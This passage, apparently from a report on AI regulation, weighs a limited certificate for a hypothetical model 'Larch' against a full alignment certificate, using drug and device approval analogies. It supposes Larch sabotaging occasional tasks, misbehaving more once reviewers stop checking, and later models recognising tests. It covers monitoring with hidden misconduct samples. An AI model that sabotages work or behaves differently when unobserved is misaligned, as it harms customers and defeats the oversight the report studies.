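| 5. Monitoring | Logs of what people read, and hidden examples of misconduct to check that they notice it |
| 6. Expiry | Data on how quickly new tools and new ways of using the model make old test results unreliable |

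The monthly reading in clause 5 would mainly catch common faults, because 3,000 clean records rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. *Certified Safe* treats regular renewal as unnecessary and relies on repeated tests, inspections and the power to revoke a certificate. But an expiry date has the advantage that the developer has to show the model is still acceptable once the date passes, whereas the regulator has to show that something is wrong to revoke a certificate.

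The alignment certificate would need much more evidence. It names no version, so the regulator would need evidence about every model called Larch. "Reliably" requires a known failure rate across all uses. "Legitimately intend" requires a written account of the intended behaviour that covers what happens when the developer and a user disagree. "New situations" requires a theory that has correctly predicted how models behave in untested situations. "When nobody is watching" requires audits that reliably find hidden faults, including accidental ones. The certificate also has no conditions or expiry date, so the evidence would have to hold after the model is retrained and when it works with badly behaved teammates. As of December 2026, no developer could supply all this.

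### How a limited approval could mislead

People could easily mistake the limited certificate for the alignment certificate. The developer might advertise Larch as "government approved", and a customer might conclude that nobody needs to check its work. Patients make a similar mistake when they assume an approved drug is safe and effective for any use, as Pharmaceutical Executive points out. Doctors can make it too. Drugwatch, a consumer website, cites a 2009 survey in which many doctors thought the FDA had approved common off-label treatments.

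Suppose Larch sabotages 1 task in 20,000, which is consistent with its clean test results. A customer that gives it a million tasks a month will get about 50 sabotaged tasks a month. If human reviewers catch 95 per cent of them, two or three get through. If the customer stops the reviews because Larch is approved, all 50 get through, and Larch might misbehave more often once nobody is checking. The regulator would also lose the reviewers' reports, which might have given it a reason to suspend the approval.

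Governments could make the same mistake by cutting their monitoring budgets or by protecting approved developers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about the device's safety. If an AI approval had the same effect, developers would have less reason to look for faults after release.

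Still, a narrow approval that the regulator can withdraw would probably reduce risk, because it would keep some bad models off the market and limit what the others could do. Suppose the review prevents 30 per cent of the harm that dangerous models would otherwise cause. Misplaced trust would outweigh this benefit only if it increased the remaining harm by more than about 43 per cent (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). In the Larch example, ending human review increases the harm twentyfold, so the regulator would have to enforce the requirement for human review on customers as well as on the developer. The regulator could also forbid the developer to describe an approved model as aligned.

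### Why the next model needs its own evidence

Approval of Larch 4.1 would be weak evidence about Larch 5, which might have new abilities and recognise tests more often. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams did worse than a single agent in the sepsis task, and that the gap varied widely by model. It was about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, 35 with Opus 4.6 and 59 with the more capable Mythos Preview. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. A regulator that had studied the earlier models would have had little idea what to expect from Mythos Preview.

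A busy regulator might be tempted to approve a new model because it resembles an approved one. American law allows this for many medical devices. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal hip implant by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, because it resembled earlier devices, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation.

Approval of Larch 4.1 would show only that that model had met the conditions on its certificate. The developer could reuse its test designs and much of its paperwork for Larch 5, but it would still have to show that its training method worked on a more capable model. To show that alignment was solved, researchers would need a method whose results they could predict for models more capable than any they had tested.
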